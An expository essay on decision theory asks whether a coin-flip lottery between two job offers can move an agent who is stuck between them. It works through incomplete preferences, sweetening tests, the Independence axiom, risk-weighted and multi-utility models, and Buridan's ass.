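# Whether a lottery can move an agent who cannot choose between two outcomes, and what this shows about indifference

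## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences should fit together and what they imply about choice when the results of acting are uncertain. One of its smaller puzzles concerns an agent who cannot choose between two outcomes. She may still want a gamble over them, even though it can only give her one of the two.

Suppose Nadia, who has a settled job in a town library, gets two job offers in the same week. A publisher would pay her much more, in the city where her parents live. A small archive would give her work she has wanted to do since she was a student, for about what she earns now. She thinks it over for two weeks, takes neither, and stays where she is. Then a recruiter who acts for both employers makes a proposal. If Nadia gives notice, he will flip a coin, and she will go to the publisher on heads and to the archive on tails. Should his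 proposal make any difference to her?

Whether the coin moves her depends on why she was stuck, what she keeps by staying put, and how she feels about gambles. The coin adds no job that she has not already passed over, but it may still move her if the difficulty was having to choose, because it makes the choice for her. Her reaction is also a clue to her state of mind beforehand, since "I can't choose" might mean that the two jobs are worth exactly the same to her, or it might mean something quite different.

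### Preferences and gaps in them

The publisher's job is A and the archive job is B. Both are *outcomes*, meaning what Nadia ends up with, described in whatever detail matters to her (the pay, the distance from her parents, the work itself). A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes, called its *prizes*, with a stated probability. The recruiter's coin is a lottery, L, whose prizes are A and B at even chances. The *default*, D, is what Nadia keeps or gets if she makes no choice, which here is the library.

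An agent *weakly prefers* A to B, written A ≽ B, when she takes A to be at least as good as B. Nadia weakly prefers a ten-dollar note to another ten-dollar note, and also to a five. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) build strict preference and indifference out of this one relation, and two yes-or-no questions cover every case:

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | Attitude | Example |
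|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A | A is a job with a free travel pass, B the same job without it |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B | A is a job with a long commute, B the same job with a short one |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | A and B are two ten-dollar notes |
| No | No | Incomparability | Perhaps the publisher and the archive |

The bottom row is the controversial one. Standard theory leaves it empty by including *completeness*, the axiom that, of any two options, the agent takes at least one to be at least as good as the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who put lotteries at the centre of utility theory in the 1940s, themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was appropriate or even convenient, in a passage that *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy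 gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a sensible person must rank these outcomes or call them equal.

Whether anything can belong in the row also depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences only as a description of choice behaviour. On that view, preferences are complete as long as the agent has to do something, and Nadia's staying at the library would count as a preference for the library. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The question about the coin makes most sense on this second view, because it assumes that different judgements can lie behind the same behaviour.

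In everyday speech, people say "I'm indifferent" when they mean only that they have no preference, which blurs the difference between the last two rows of the table. In decision theory, an agent is indifferent only if they judge the two options exactly equal. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, largely avoid the word because of this ambiguity. Philosophers of value draw further distinctions that matter less here. Ruth Chang, for example, holds that two things can be "on a par", which is a positive relation rather than a failure of comparison. This report uses "incomparability" for any case in which an agent neither prefers one option nor judges the two equal.

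### The sweetening test

Telling an exact tie from a gap takes care because the agent reports no preference in either case. The usual method, *sweetening*, is to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the agent then prefers it.

Suppose that A and B are exactly equal for Nadia. On the definition that Bales and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Broome, this means that neither option is better than the other, anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Now suppose the publisher adds a single payment of 20 dollars to A, and call the improved offer A+.

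1. A+ is better than A, since it is the same job and 20 dollars more.
2. Anything better than A is better than B, since A and B are equal.
3. So A+ is better than B.

If both jobs stood at exactly 500 points on some scale, and 20 dollars were worth one point, the publisher would now lead by 501 to 500, which would be enough to decide the choice. So if Nadia would rather have the 20 dollars than not, but is still as stuck as she was, the two jobs were never equal to her.

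Most people would probably not let 20 dollars decide between two careers. Joseph Raz made the point with a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist, in which a slight improvement to the legal career does not seem to make it the better one. Bales and colleagues use a graver case. A flood threatens your mother and an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not, yet you would not see it as a reason to save your father. Bales and colleagues think the same pattern appears in trivial choices. Someone torn between a picnic and bowling need not choose bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has risen by ten cents.

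The test is older than these examples. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Savage (1972) proposed that if a person is truly indifferent between two acts, an "arbitrarily small bonus" attached to either should decide the matter. He was not quite satisfied with the test, because whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person. That is no great worry with 20 dollars and Nadia, but it could be with a bonus that some people would not want. Savage also disliked the obvious alternative of asking people to look inward and report whether they felt a preference. He wanted decisions to settle the question, at least in principle. Yet he conceded that people have "sensations of indecision or vacillation" that one may be reluctant to call indifference, and he guessed, without claiming to know, that a theory with room for incomparable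 acts would turn out to be a dead end. A number of philosophers have since pursued such theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the later history of the argument from Duncan Luce, who in 1958 credited it to Howard Raiffa, to Chang, who named it the small improvement argument.

The test can rule out a tie more reliably than it can confirm one. Suppose someone is unmoved by a bonus of 15 dollars or less but swayed by anything larger. A 20-dollar bonus would sway her just as it would sway a person with a tie, which is why Savage asked for a bonus as small as you like. And when sweetening fails, the test does not show what the agent has instead of a tie. The two jobs may be incomparable, or one may be better by Nadia's own standards even though she cannot tell which. Some philosophers prefer to say that "at least as good as" is vague, as "bald" is,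 so that there is no settled fact about which job is better.

### Paralysis and what may lie behind it

An onlooker sees only that Nadia stayed at the library. In this report, *paralysis* means the behaviour of staying with the default or not choosing, whatever attitude causes it.

Difficulty choosing between options is fairly common, and it can have consequences. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) cites Redelmeier and Shafir's (1995) finding that some physicians who were ready to prescribe from a smaller set of drugs would prescribe nothing once the set contained one more. Redelmeier and Shafir attributed this to the difficulty of deciding between two medications. Tversky and Shafir, in *Choice under Conflict*, had earlier described several studies in which people became more likely to put off a decision, look for new alternatives or take the default when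 the experimenters enlarged or improved the set of options. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) summarises their result: people deferred more when two options involved a trade-off than when there was only one option or when one of the two was clearly better. An agent who always picks the most valuable option should not behave like this, since adding options cannot make the best one worse.

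At least four attitudes can leave an agent unable to choose. One is judging the options exactly tied, as in the fable of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bales of hay. Another is judging them incomparable. Nadia may know everything she needs to about both jobs and still find that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

Or she may lack information. Perhaps she has heard that the publisher is in financial trouble and wants to see the accounts. Under expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability, waiting is worthwhile if she expects to do better by looking at more evidence first than by deciding at once. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who follows this theory will always look at relevant evidence if it is free. Dhar's *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option* contrasts this motive with a more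 psychological one. Search theory predicts that people will decline to choose when nothing attracts them or when further search has benefits, whereas the psychological literature suggests that they may decline in order to avoid a difficult trade-off. Sweetening does not reliably distinguish missing information from incomparability, because someone who suspects that one job is much better, and expects to find out which next week, may also be unmoved by an extra 20 dollars.

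A coin can also attract people because they dislike deciding, which has little to do with the jobs themselves. Nadia might have a mild preference for the archive and still not want to be the one who turned down the city where her parents live. Lederman (2023) remarks in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that lots of people will take a coin flip whenever it gets them out of having to decide. A seminar paper at the Toulouse School of Economics (2013) tested whether some people would hand a decision to a coin to escape responsibility for it.

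Real cases will often mix these attitudes. *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), a review of research on why people postpone, fail to act or accept things as they are, proposes a model in which both emotion and reasoning about benefits and drawbacks play a part. In theorizing, it helps to consider the attitudes one at a time, because the coin may have a different value under each.

### Two tests that use a lottery

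There are two ways to put a lottery to a stuck agent.

In the *lottery-equality test* (not an established term), the tester asks whether Nadia values L exactly as much as A and exactly as much as B. The test relies on a requirement, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risk, that an agent who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either of them and a lottery over them. Only some theories of rational choice satisfy this requirement. If Nadia cannot choose between the coin and the publisher, she may value them equally, or there may be a second gap. The tester therefore has to sweeten again, and adding another 20 dollars to one side or the other would help to show which is the case.

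The *default test* is whether an agent who would not give up D for either A or B would give it up for L. Lederman illustrates it with Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She cannot decide among three options: keep what she has, give up two matchsticks for four marbles, or give up two marbles for four matchsticks. While she is still undecided, someone replaces that choice with another. She may keep what she has, or let a coin flip select one of the two trades. Lederman stipulates that Mira neither enjoys nor dislikes games of chance as such, so neither a love of gambling nor a wish to be rid of the decision can explain her answer. Should she now want the flip? Lederman gives a plausible argument on each side.

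The two tests can give different results because they compare the lottery with different things. In the lottery-equality test, the agent compares L with its own prizes. In the default test, she compares it with something that may not be one of the prizes. A person could judge the publisher, the archive and the coin equal and still keep her library job because she prefers it to all three. A person who enjoys gambling could like the coin more than either job, but not enough to resign from the library. It is also conceivable that someone judges the coin equal to neither job but still prefers it to the library. So a tester cannot infer the result of one test from the result of the other.

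### What the agent keeps by not choosing

How much we can learn from the default test depends on how D compares with A and B. If D is better than both, the agent should clearly keep it. That leaves three situations.

**D is worse than both A and B.** In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. The physicians may be a milder instance, if they thought either drug better than none. An agent who cannot choose in such a case gets the outcome she ranks last. The default test does not strictly arise, because she would give up D for A or for B if either were offered alone. A coin might still change what she does, by letting her act without having to choose between A and B herself.

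**D is one of the two outcomes.** Bales and colleagues consider an agent who already holds A and gets an offer to swap it for B. If Nadia already worked for the publisher and only the archive were offering her a job, her default would be A, and the coin would give her an even chance of staying where she is. Whether she would give up D for L would then depend on how she compares L with one of its own prizes, so the default test would repeat half of the lottery-equality test.

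**D is a third outcome that the agent ranks neither above nor below either of the other two.** This is Mira's position, and it is also Nadia's if she considers the library neither better nor worse than the publisher or the archive. She would then stay if only one of them had called, whichever it was. A tester could make her each offer separately and see whether she goes, to find out whether she is in this position or prefers both jobs to her own but can't choose between them.

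## Why a lottery over two equally good outcomes is worth the same as each

Suppose the two jobs are exactly equal to Nadia. The recruiter's coin flip then seems to be worth as much to her as either job. If each job is worth 500 points, she gets 500 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the average is 500. This calculation assumes that every outcome has a number and that an agent should average the numbers. The same conclusion follows without either assumption from one axiom about mixing, and that argument also covers agents whose preferences have gaps.

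### The argument from Independence

The axiom is *Independence*. An agent satisfies it if she weakly prefers one option to another exactly when she still does so after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third option. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, writes it as

p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r,

where α is any probability above zero, and αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise.

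To see why the axiom is appealing, suppose the recruiter will toss a coin. On heads, Nadia goes to the publisher whatever she says. On tails, she goes to the publisher or the archive, whichever she names. It seems she should name the job she prefers, because her answer doesn't affect what happens on heads. Neither job can make the other more valuable to her, because she will never have both.

The recruiter's actual offer differs from the plain publisher's job in just this way:

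| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's job (A) | Publisher | Publisher |
| The coin (L) | Publisher | Archive |

The proof takes four steps.

1. A is the same as ½A + ½A, since a coin that sends Nadia to the publisher on both sides simply sends her to the publisher.
2. L is ½B + ½A.
3. So L is what results from mixing B half and half with A, and A is what results from mixing A half and half with A.
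4. By Independence, L ≽ A exactly when B ≽ A, and A ≽ L exactly when A ≽ B.

The two yes-or-no questions that define an attitude therefore have the same answers for L and A as for B and A. Nadia prefers the coin to the publisher exactly when she prefers the archive to the publisher, and she finds the coin and the publisher equal or incomparable exactly when she finds the two jobs equal or incomparable, respectively. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that the coin compares with the archive just as the publisher does.

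L can therefore never be better than both of its prizes, since it is better than A only if B is better than A, and better than B only if A is better than B. The argument doesn't assume completeness, and it also holds if the coin is biased nine to one. If Nadia prefers the archive, she ranks the coin flip between the two jobs. If she can't compare the jobs, she can't compare the coin flip with either of them, although some philosophers reject Independence for agents with incomplete preferences.

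If Nadia values both jobs at 500 points, a coin toss between them is also worth 500 points, so a 20-dollar bonus for accepting the toss should make her prefer it to either job.

The first step of the proof assumes that the toss itself makes no difference to the agent. *Risk*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, retells Mark Machina's example of a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either of her children, because tossing is fairer. The lottery is worth more to her than either outcome, so the equality fails for her, as it does for anyone else who values the toss for its own sake.

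### Doing without Independence

Many people's preferences violate Independence even when they have no trouble ranking the options. The best-known example comes from Maurice Allais. In the version in *Risk*, an urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green balls and one blue ball. The first bet pays £1,000 on green or blue, and the second pays £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. If both bets pay nothing on red, many people take the second. If both pay £1,000 on red, many people take the first, which now guarantees £1,000. Under Independence, changing what both bets pay on red should not affect which is better. Some theorists call the switch irrational, but *Risk* argues that it is not incoherent to want a predictable result.

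Whoever is right about this, a much weaker principle is enough to prove that a lottery over two equally good outcomes is worth the same as each. According to *outcome dominance*, a lottery is at least as good as a given outcome if all its prizes are, and at most as good if all its prizes are. Suppose A and B are equally good, and L is a lottery between them. Both prizes are at least as good as A, so L is too. Both are also at most as good as A, so the same is true of L. L is therefore exactly as good as A and, by the same reasoning, exactly as good as B.

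The argument doesn't apply if the jobs are incomparable, because then neither job is at least as good as the other. Outcome dominance therefore doesn't settle how the coin compares with either job. For agents with gaps in their preferences, that comparison depends largely on whether rationality requires Independence.

On theories that drop Independence but keep outcome dominance, a coin flip between two certain and equally good prizes is still worth the same as either prize. One such theory is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Doody compares with the standard theory in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*. The expected utility of a lottery with two prizes is the value of the worse prize plus p times the possible gain above it, where p is the probability of that gain. Buchak's rule replaces p with r(p), where r is a *risk function* that reflects the agent's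 attitude to risk. In her usual example, r(p) = p², so an even chance of a gain counts for a quarter of the gain instead of half. Such an agent is cautious, or in Buchak's term "risk-avoidant".

When a coin flip decides between the two tied jobs, the agent gets a job worth 500 either way, with no chance of anything better. The lottery is therefore worth 500 + ¼ × 0 = 500. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because neither result is worse for her than the other.

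### When a prize is itself a gamble

This changes if one of the options is uncertain. Suppose, on a new scale, that the publisher's job is worth 10 for certain, while the archive's job is worth 40 if a grant comes through and 0 if it doesn't. The chances of getting the grant are even. With r(p) = p², the archive's job is worth 0 + ¼ × 40 = 10, so Nadia is indifferent between them.

Now the recruiter offers to toss his coin. Nadia has a quarter chance of ending up with 0, a half chance of 10 and a quarter chance of 40. When there are more than two possible results, Buchak's rule is to rank them from worst to best and to multiply each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that much. Nadia has a ¾ chance of at least 10 and a ¼ chance of 40, so the coin is worth

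0 + (¾)² × 10 + (¼)² × 30 = 5.625 + 1.875 = 7.5.

She values each job at 10 and the toss between them at 7.5.

The loss arises because the risk function squares probabilities, and the square of an average is always less than the average of the squares, unless the numbers are the same. The publisher guarantees the first 10 points, so they get a weight of 1. The archive offers them at even chances, so they get a weight of ¼. The average of these weights is 0.625, but the coin gives her a ¾ chance of the 10 points, and the square of ¾ is only 0.5625. Similarly, the remaining 30 points get a weight of 0.0625 with the coin, while the average of their weights is 0.125.

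This result does not violate outcome dominance, because Nadia may now end up with something worth 0, which is worse than the publisher's job. The result depends on her considering the overall chances. If she first replaced the archive with a guaranteed 10, which she regards as equally good, and only then considered the coin, she would see a toss between 10 and 10.

This makes the lottery-equality test harder to use in practice, because real jobs are themselves gambles. Publishers fail and grants fall through, so Nadia could rank the coin below both jobs and still judge the jobs exactly equal. Banknotes would suit the test better because their value is less uncertain.

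### Betweenness

Satisfying *betweenness* is enough for an agent to avoid the drop from 10 to 7.5, even if she doesn't satisfy all of Independence. The economists Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel studied this axiom in the 1980s. As Lin states it, an agent who prefers p to q ranks every mixture of the two below p and above q, and an agent who is indifferent between p and q is also indifferent between each of them and every mixture of the two. An agent with complete preferences who satisfies Independence also satisfies betweenness. But betweenness only covers mixing two options with each other, whereas Independence also covers mixing each of them with a third.

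Chew's weighted utility theory shows that one of the two axioms can hold without the other. Each result x has a utility u(x) and a weight g(x). The value of a lottery is the sum of probability × weight × utility over its results, divided by the sum of probability × weight. Suppose Nadia gives the bad result at the archive (0 points) a weight of 3, because it stands out to her, and gives the other results a weight of 1. The archive is then worth (½ × 3 × 0 + ½ × 1 × 40) ÷ (½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = 20 ÷ 2 = 10, the same as the publisher. The coin is worth (¼ × 3 × 0 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 40) ÷ (¼ × 3 + ½ + ¼) = 15 ÷ 1.5, which is also 10.

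| Rule | Publisher | Archive | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Weighted utility, with triple weight on 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Nadia still violates Independence under weighted utility. If we mix each job half and half with a guaranteed 40, the mixture with the publisher is worth 25 and the mixture with the archive is worth 20, although she judged the two jobs equal. So an agent can be cautious, violate Independence, and still value a coin toss between two tied gambles exactly as much as either gamble.

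Lin also illustrates the difference geometrically. With three possible prizes, every lottery is a point in a triangle. Under betweenness, all the lotteries an agent ranks equal to a given one lie on a straight line, and under Independence these lines are also parallel. Any coin toss between two tied gambles, fair or biased, is a point on the segment joining them, so it lies on the same line.

### May a cautious agent break ties with a coin?

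Risk-weighted theory violates betweenness, and Doody argues that this is a serious problem. He imagines two sisters who value money in proportion to its amount. Eunice maximises expected utility, and Reu follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². They can choose between two free bets on a horse with a one in four chance of winning. The bet for the horse pays $4 if it wins and $2 if it loses. The bet against pays $1 if it wins and $3 if it loses. Eunice values each bet at $2.50 and Reu values each at $2.125, so both sisters are indifferent between the bets.

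Eunice can toss a coin to choose between the two bets, since the toss is worth $2.50 to her, the same as each bet. But Reu values the toss at about $2.03, less than either bet. Her theory requires her to take an option with the highest risk-weighted value, so she may take either bet but may not toss a coin to decide which.

The toss also doesn't seem riskier than the bets. All three have the same mean and the same variance (a standard measure of how far results stray from the mean). Buchak defines risk aversion in terms of *mean-preserving spreads*, which keep the average fixed while moving value towards the extremes. The toss is also no riskier than either bet by that measure.

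A ban on tossing coins still lets Reu take one of the bets, so Doody asks what she should do if she knows in advance that she will face a tie. If she opens Door 1, she may take one of three equally good prizes: the bet for the horse, the bet against it, or $2.125 in cash. If she opens Door 2, she gets $2.0625. She prefers every prize behind Door 1 to the one behind Door 2, but she has no idea which of the three she will take. If she gives each a one in three chance, opening Door 1 is a lottery that she values at exactly $2, so she should open Door 2. This violates a principle Doody calls Menu Superiority, which says that one should not prefer a menu on which every item is worse than everything on the other menu.

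Reu might avoid this by choosing in stages. She could consider one prize, decide whether to take it, and go on to the other two only if she turns it down. But she values a tie between the other two at less than $2.125, whichever they are, so she takes the first prize she considers. Her prize then depends on where she starts, even though the order shouldn't matter. If she instead compares two prizes first and then compares the winner with the third, she can arrange the comparisons so that Door 1 is worth about $2.08, and she should open it. Eunice avoids these problems because she values all the procedures equally.

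Doody considers several replies. One is that different sequences of choices are different decision problems, so we should expect different answers. He responds that Reu actually faces a single choice, and the sequences are only different ways of thinking it through. Another reply is that she should also be uncertain about which procedure she will use, and work out the value of the menu from that. But the best procedures are the ones on which she takes the first prize she considers, and she is indifferent about which prize to consider first, so she faces the same tie between procedures. A third reply is that rationality may not settle what she should do. Doody regards this as a last resort, because the problem can arise whenever such an agent is indifferent between risky gambles.

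The reply I would expect most defenders of the theory to reach for is

 that Reu should make a plan and stick to it. She could decide to open Door 1 and take the cash, which is worth $2.125 to her. Doody answers with an argument of Johanna Thoma's that if risk-weighted agents always choose whole plans in this way, their choices will be approximately those of expected utility maximisers, and the theory loses what made it distinctive. That is a strong objection to sticking to plans as a general policy. It is weaker against someone who does so only to break ties, since Reu will never have to act against a later preference: once she is through the door, she ranks nothing above the cash.

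### Buridan's ass

Buridan's ass stands between two equally good bales of hay and cannot choose one. Suppose someone gives it a coin. It now has three equally good ways to get a meal: walking to the left bale, walking to the right bale, or tossing the coin to decide. If the ass could not move before because it had no reason to prefer one bale, it has no reason to prefer the toss either.

Buridan's ass has an excellent reason to toss the coin rather than starve, but it had just as good a reason to eat from the left bale rather than starve. It has no reason to favour one bale over the other, and a lottery over the two can't give it one.

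Some philosophers have denied that such ties exist. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, cites Leibniz, who held that small, unnoticed perceptions always incline us toward one option. Even if Leibniz were right, the coin would be no more use. The toss would be worth less than the slightly better bale and more than the other, so the ass would do best to go straight to the better one.

Champagne thinks that these philosophers are trying to protect the assumption that a theory of rational choice must always single out one option, and that they should give it up. However precisely a shopper learns the weights of two soup cans, at some point the weights match exactly or the shopper stops caring about the difference, so the tie returns. Al-Ghazali, who wrote before Buridan, described a man facing two equally tempting dates (the fruit) and concluded that people must be able to tell two similar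 things apart, which lets them take one.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this capacity *picking* in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". People *choose* among options when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a phrase Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. They *pick* when they have no such differences in preference, as when they take one of many identical cans from a supermarket shelf. Sunstein thinks that life is full of picking and that picking is easier than choosing. An agent who can pick does not need to toss a coin. If she tosses one anyway, she has picked the toss over the two outcomes, which are each just as good.

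Picking and tossing a coin are easy to confuse because both are arbitrary. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone (2011) holds that when someone picks, a causal process unrelated to reasons settles what she takes, and that a formal lottery such as a coin toss is a related but different phenomenon.

### The regress objection to deciding by coin

*Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao 2025) reports an objection by the philosopher Eugene Chislenko that tossing coins can't be a general way to settle ties. Before tossing a coin, the agent has to decide which coin to use and which option to assign to heads, and these decisions are ties too. If she settles them with another coin, she has to decide which coin to use for that, and so on without end. At some point she must settle a tie another way, and she might as well have settled the original tie that way.

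Nadia avoids part of this regress because the recruiter brings the coin and has already assigned the publisher to heads. She still has to accept his proposal rather than ask for one of the jobs outright, and if the coin flip and the two jobs are all equally good, accepting is itself a pick. So the objection shows that coins can't replace picking, but not that there is anything wrong with using one, since an agent loses nothing by flipping a coin between two sure outcomes that are equally good.

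There may also be reasons to randomise that have nothing to do with ties. *Why Be Random?*, which is about when an agent with a free coin should use it, finds a deep connection between randomising and limited memory. Shao's reason is regret. He argues that people regret a bad result less if they feel less responsible for it, and that they tend to put the result of a coin toss down to luck. In his example, someone is deciding between two restaurants. He knows that one would be worth 10 to him and the other 5, but can't remember which. Choosing either restaurant himself has an expected value of 7.5, minus something for the regret he may feel if it is the wrong one. Tossing a coin has the same expected value but a smaller deduction for regret, so he should prefer it.

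This is compatible with the equality. If the toss changes how he will feel afterwards, then heads gets him the same meal with less regret than if he had chosen that restaurant himself. That is a different, better outcome, and a lottery over two outcomes improved in this way can easily be better than either of the originals.

Shao extends the argument to cases without a tie. If the diner is 51 per cent confident that the first restaurant is better, choosing it has an expected value of 7.55 before regret, compared with 7.5 for the toss. The toss is still better if it reduces his expected regret by more than 0.05. Shao is more tentative about this case, because some people would say that a diner has nothing to regret if he made the best choice on the information he had.

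## How a lottery can move an agent whom neither of its prizes would move

If Nadia's two job offers are equally good to her, the recruiter's coin flip is no better than either one, so it gives her no new reason to leave the library. If she can't compare the offers, the flip may get her to leave when neither job would. The flip still won't be better than either job, but it may compare differently with the library than they do. Showing this requires a notation for preferences that have gaps.

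### Several utility functions at once

Expected utility theory uses a single utility function to give each outcome a number, and it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. This rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, because one of any two averages is at least as great as the other.

The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory without this restriction in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that none of the axioms described real people accurately, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a standard for rational people. He doubted that rationality requires a person to have a definite preference between every two lotteries, some of which involve situations the person will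 never face.

The economist Truman Bewley (2002) explains in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* that Aumann gave conditions under which a single utility function always assigns the preferred option a higher number, even if the agent cannot choose between some options. But one option can have a higher number than another without the agent preferring it, so we can't use the function to identify which pairs the agent cannot choose between.

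A *utility set* can. The agent has several utility functions at once, and she prefers one option to another only if none of the functions ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If one function favours the first option and another favours the second, she can't compare them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries have this form if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. In the notation of Leonetti (2022), who extends the theorem in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, there is a set U of utility functions such that

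p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u over the prizes of p, weighted by their probabilities.

The theorem needs three assumptions about the agent's weak preferences:

- They are reflexive and transitive. She takes every lottery to be at least as good as itself, and if she weakly prefers p to q and q to r, she weakly prefers p to r.
- They satisfy Independence.
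- They are continuous. If p and q change gradually towards two other lotteries, and she weakly prefers the first to the second all the way, she also does so at the end.

Conversely, anyone who compares lotteries by a utility set satisfies all three. So anyone who rejects Independence for agents with gaps must also reject utility sets of this kind.

To interpret the functions, Leonetti suggests that the agent may be unsure of her future tastes, or that "the agent" may be a group of people with one function each. He also mentions a car buyer who has to consider price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. For Nadia, each function can be a complete way of weighing everything that matters in a job, and she hasn't settled on one.

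### How the coin beats the library

Suppose Nadia has two such ways of weighing things. The first puts most of the weight on pay and living near her parents, and the second puts most of it on the work itself.

| | Publisher (A) | Archive (B) | Library (D) | Coin (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Second function | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |

The publisher scores 10 on the first function and 1 on the second, the archive scores 1 and 10, and the library scores 5 on both. Each new job scores higher than the library on one function and lower on the other, so Nadia doesn't prefer either job to the library, or the library to either job. She would therefore stay at the library if only one employer had called. But the coin scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 on both functions, so she prefers it to the library.

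This doesn't require her to compare a point on one function with a point on the other. If we multiplied every number on the second function by 100, the coin would still beat the library there, by 550 to 500, and nothing else would change.

The 5.5 is also not the value of a compromise between the jobs, such as mornings at the publisher and afternoons at the archive. Independence is an axiom about chances and would be strange for physical mixtures. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's preferences over mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it.

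One way to understand the result is to suppose that Nadia settled on a weighted average of the two functions. With 80 per cent of the weight on the first, the publisher would be worth 8.2 and the archive 2.8. With 80 per cent on the second, these values would be reversed. With equal weights, each job would be worth 5.5. Whatever weights she chooses, at least one of the two jobs beats the library's 5, but which one depends on the weights, whereas the coin is always worth 5.5.

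The equal-weight average also shows the limits of a single function. It ranks the coin above the library, as Nadia does, but it also ranks both jobs above the library, though she prefers neither job to the library.

We can also measure this effect. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how unsure an agent is about a lottery over money by the range of guaranteed amounts that she neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. We can do something similar for Nadia with outcomes that, like the library, have the same score on both functions. She can't compare the publisher with any such outcome that scores between 1 and 10, a range of nine points. For the coin the range is zero, since it scores 5.5 on both functions. The two functions therefore give the same score to leaving on a coin toss, although they give different scores to whichever job she ends up in.

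Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks, is in the same position if one of her functions counts marbles and the other counts matchsticks. In one of her two trades she gets four marbles for two matchsticks, and in the other she gets four matchsticks for two marbles. A coin flip between the trades gains her, on average, one marble and one matchstick.

### Which odds and which defaults work

A fair coin is not the only lottery that would move Nadia. If p is the chance of the publisher, the lottery scores

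- 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p on the first function, and
- 1p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p on the second.

The first score is at least 5 when p is at least 4/9, and the second is at least 5 when p is at most 5/9. So Nadia prefers the lottery to the library whenever p, the chance of the publisher, is between 4/9 and 5/9. When p is 60 per cent, the scores are 6.4 and 4.6, and she again cannot choose between the lottery and the library.

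The end points count because one function may be tied as long as the other favours the lottery. At exactly 4/9, the scores are 5 and 6. But even a tiny additional chance of the archive would bring the first score below 5 and remove the preference. One might want an axiom that rules this out by requiring that, if you prefer x to y, a small enough chance of getting some third thing instead of x doesn't change that. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, show that if an agent satisfies this axiom, Independence and a continuity condition that follows from the one above, and she prefers at least one thing to another, then her preferences are complete. Defenders of gaps who keep Independence therefore have to give up either this axiom or the continuity condition. Bewley's definition of preference requires every expected value to be strictly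 higher, which excludes the end points. This is unlikely to affect Nadia in practice, since it matters only if she is offered odds exactly at an end point.

The value of the default matters much more. If the library scores d on both functions, the lottery has to satisfy 1 + 9p ≥ d and 10 − 9p ≥ d.

| Library's score on both functions | Chances of the publisher at which Nadia prefers the lottery |
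|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 to 8/9 |
| 3 | 2/9 to 7/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 5 | 4/9 to 5/9 |
| 5.4 | about 0.489 to 0.511 |
| 6 | None |

If the library scores 6 on both functions, Nadia still can't compare it with either job, but no lottery over the two jobs will get her to leave. The two scores of any such lottery add up to 11, so they can't both be 6 or more. She prefers the library to the fair coin, which scores 5.5 on both functions. So a lottery can also be worse than the default when neither of its prizes is.

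The result also requires that no function put both new jobs below the library. Suppose the library scores 5 again, but Nadia has a third function that puts most of the weight on job security and gives each new job 2 and the library 5. Every lottery over the new jobs scores 2 on this function, below the library's 5, so no lottery can move her, even though the comparisons between the library and each job are as unsettled as before.

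### The three situations again

Under Independence, whether the coin can add anything depends on which of the three kinds of default Nadia has.

**D is one of the two outcomes.** If Nadia already works for the publisher, taking the coin would lower her score from 10 to 5.5 on the first function and raise it from 1 to 5.5 on the second. So she can't compare the coin with her job, which is what Independence implies.

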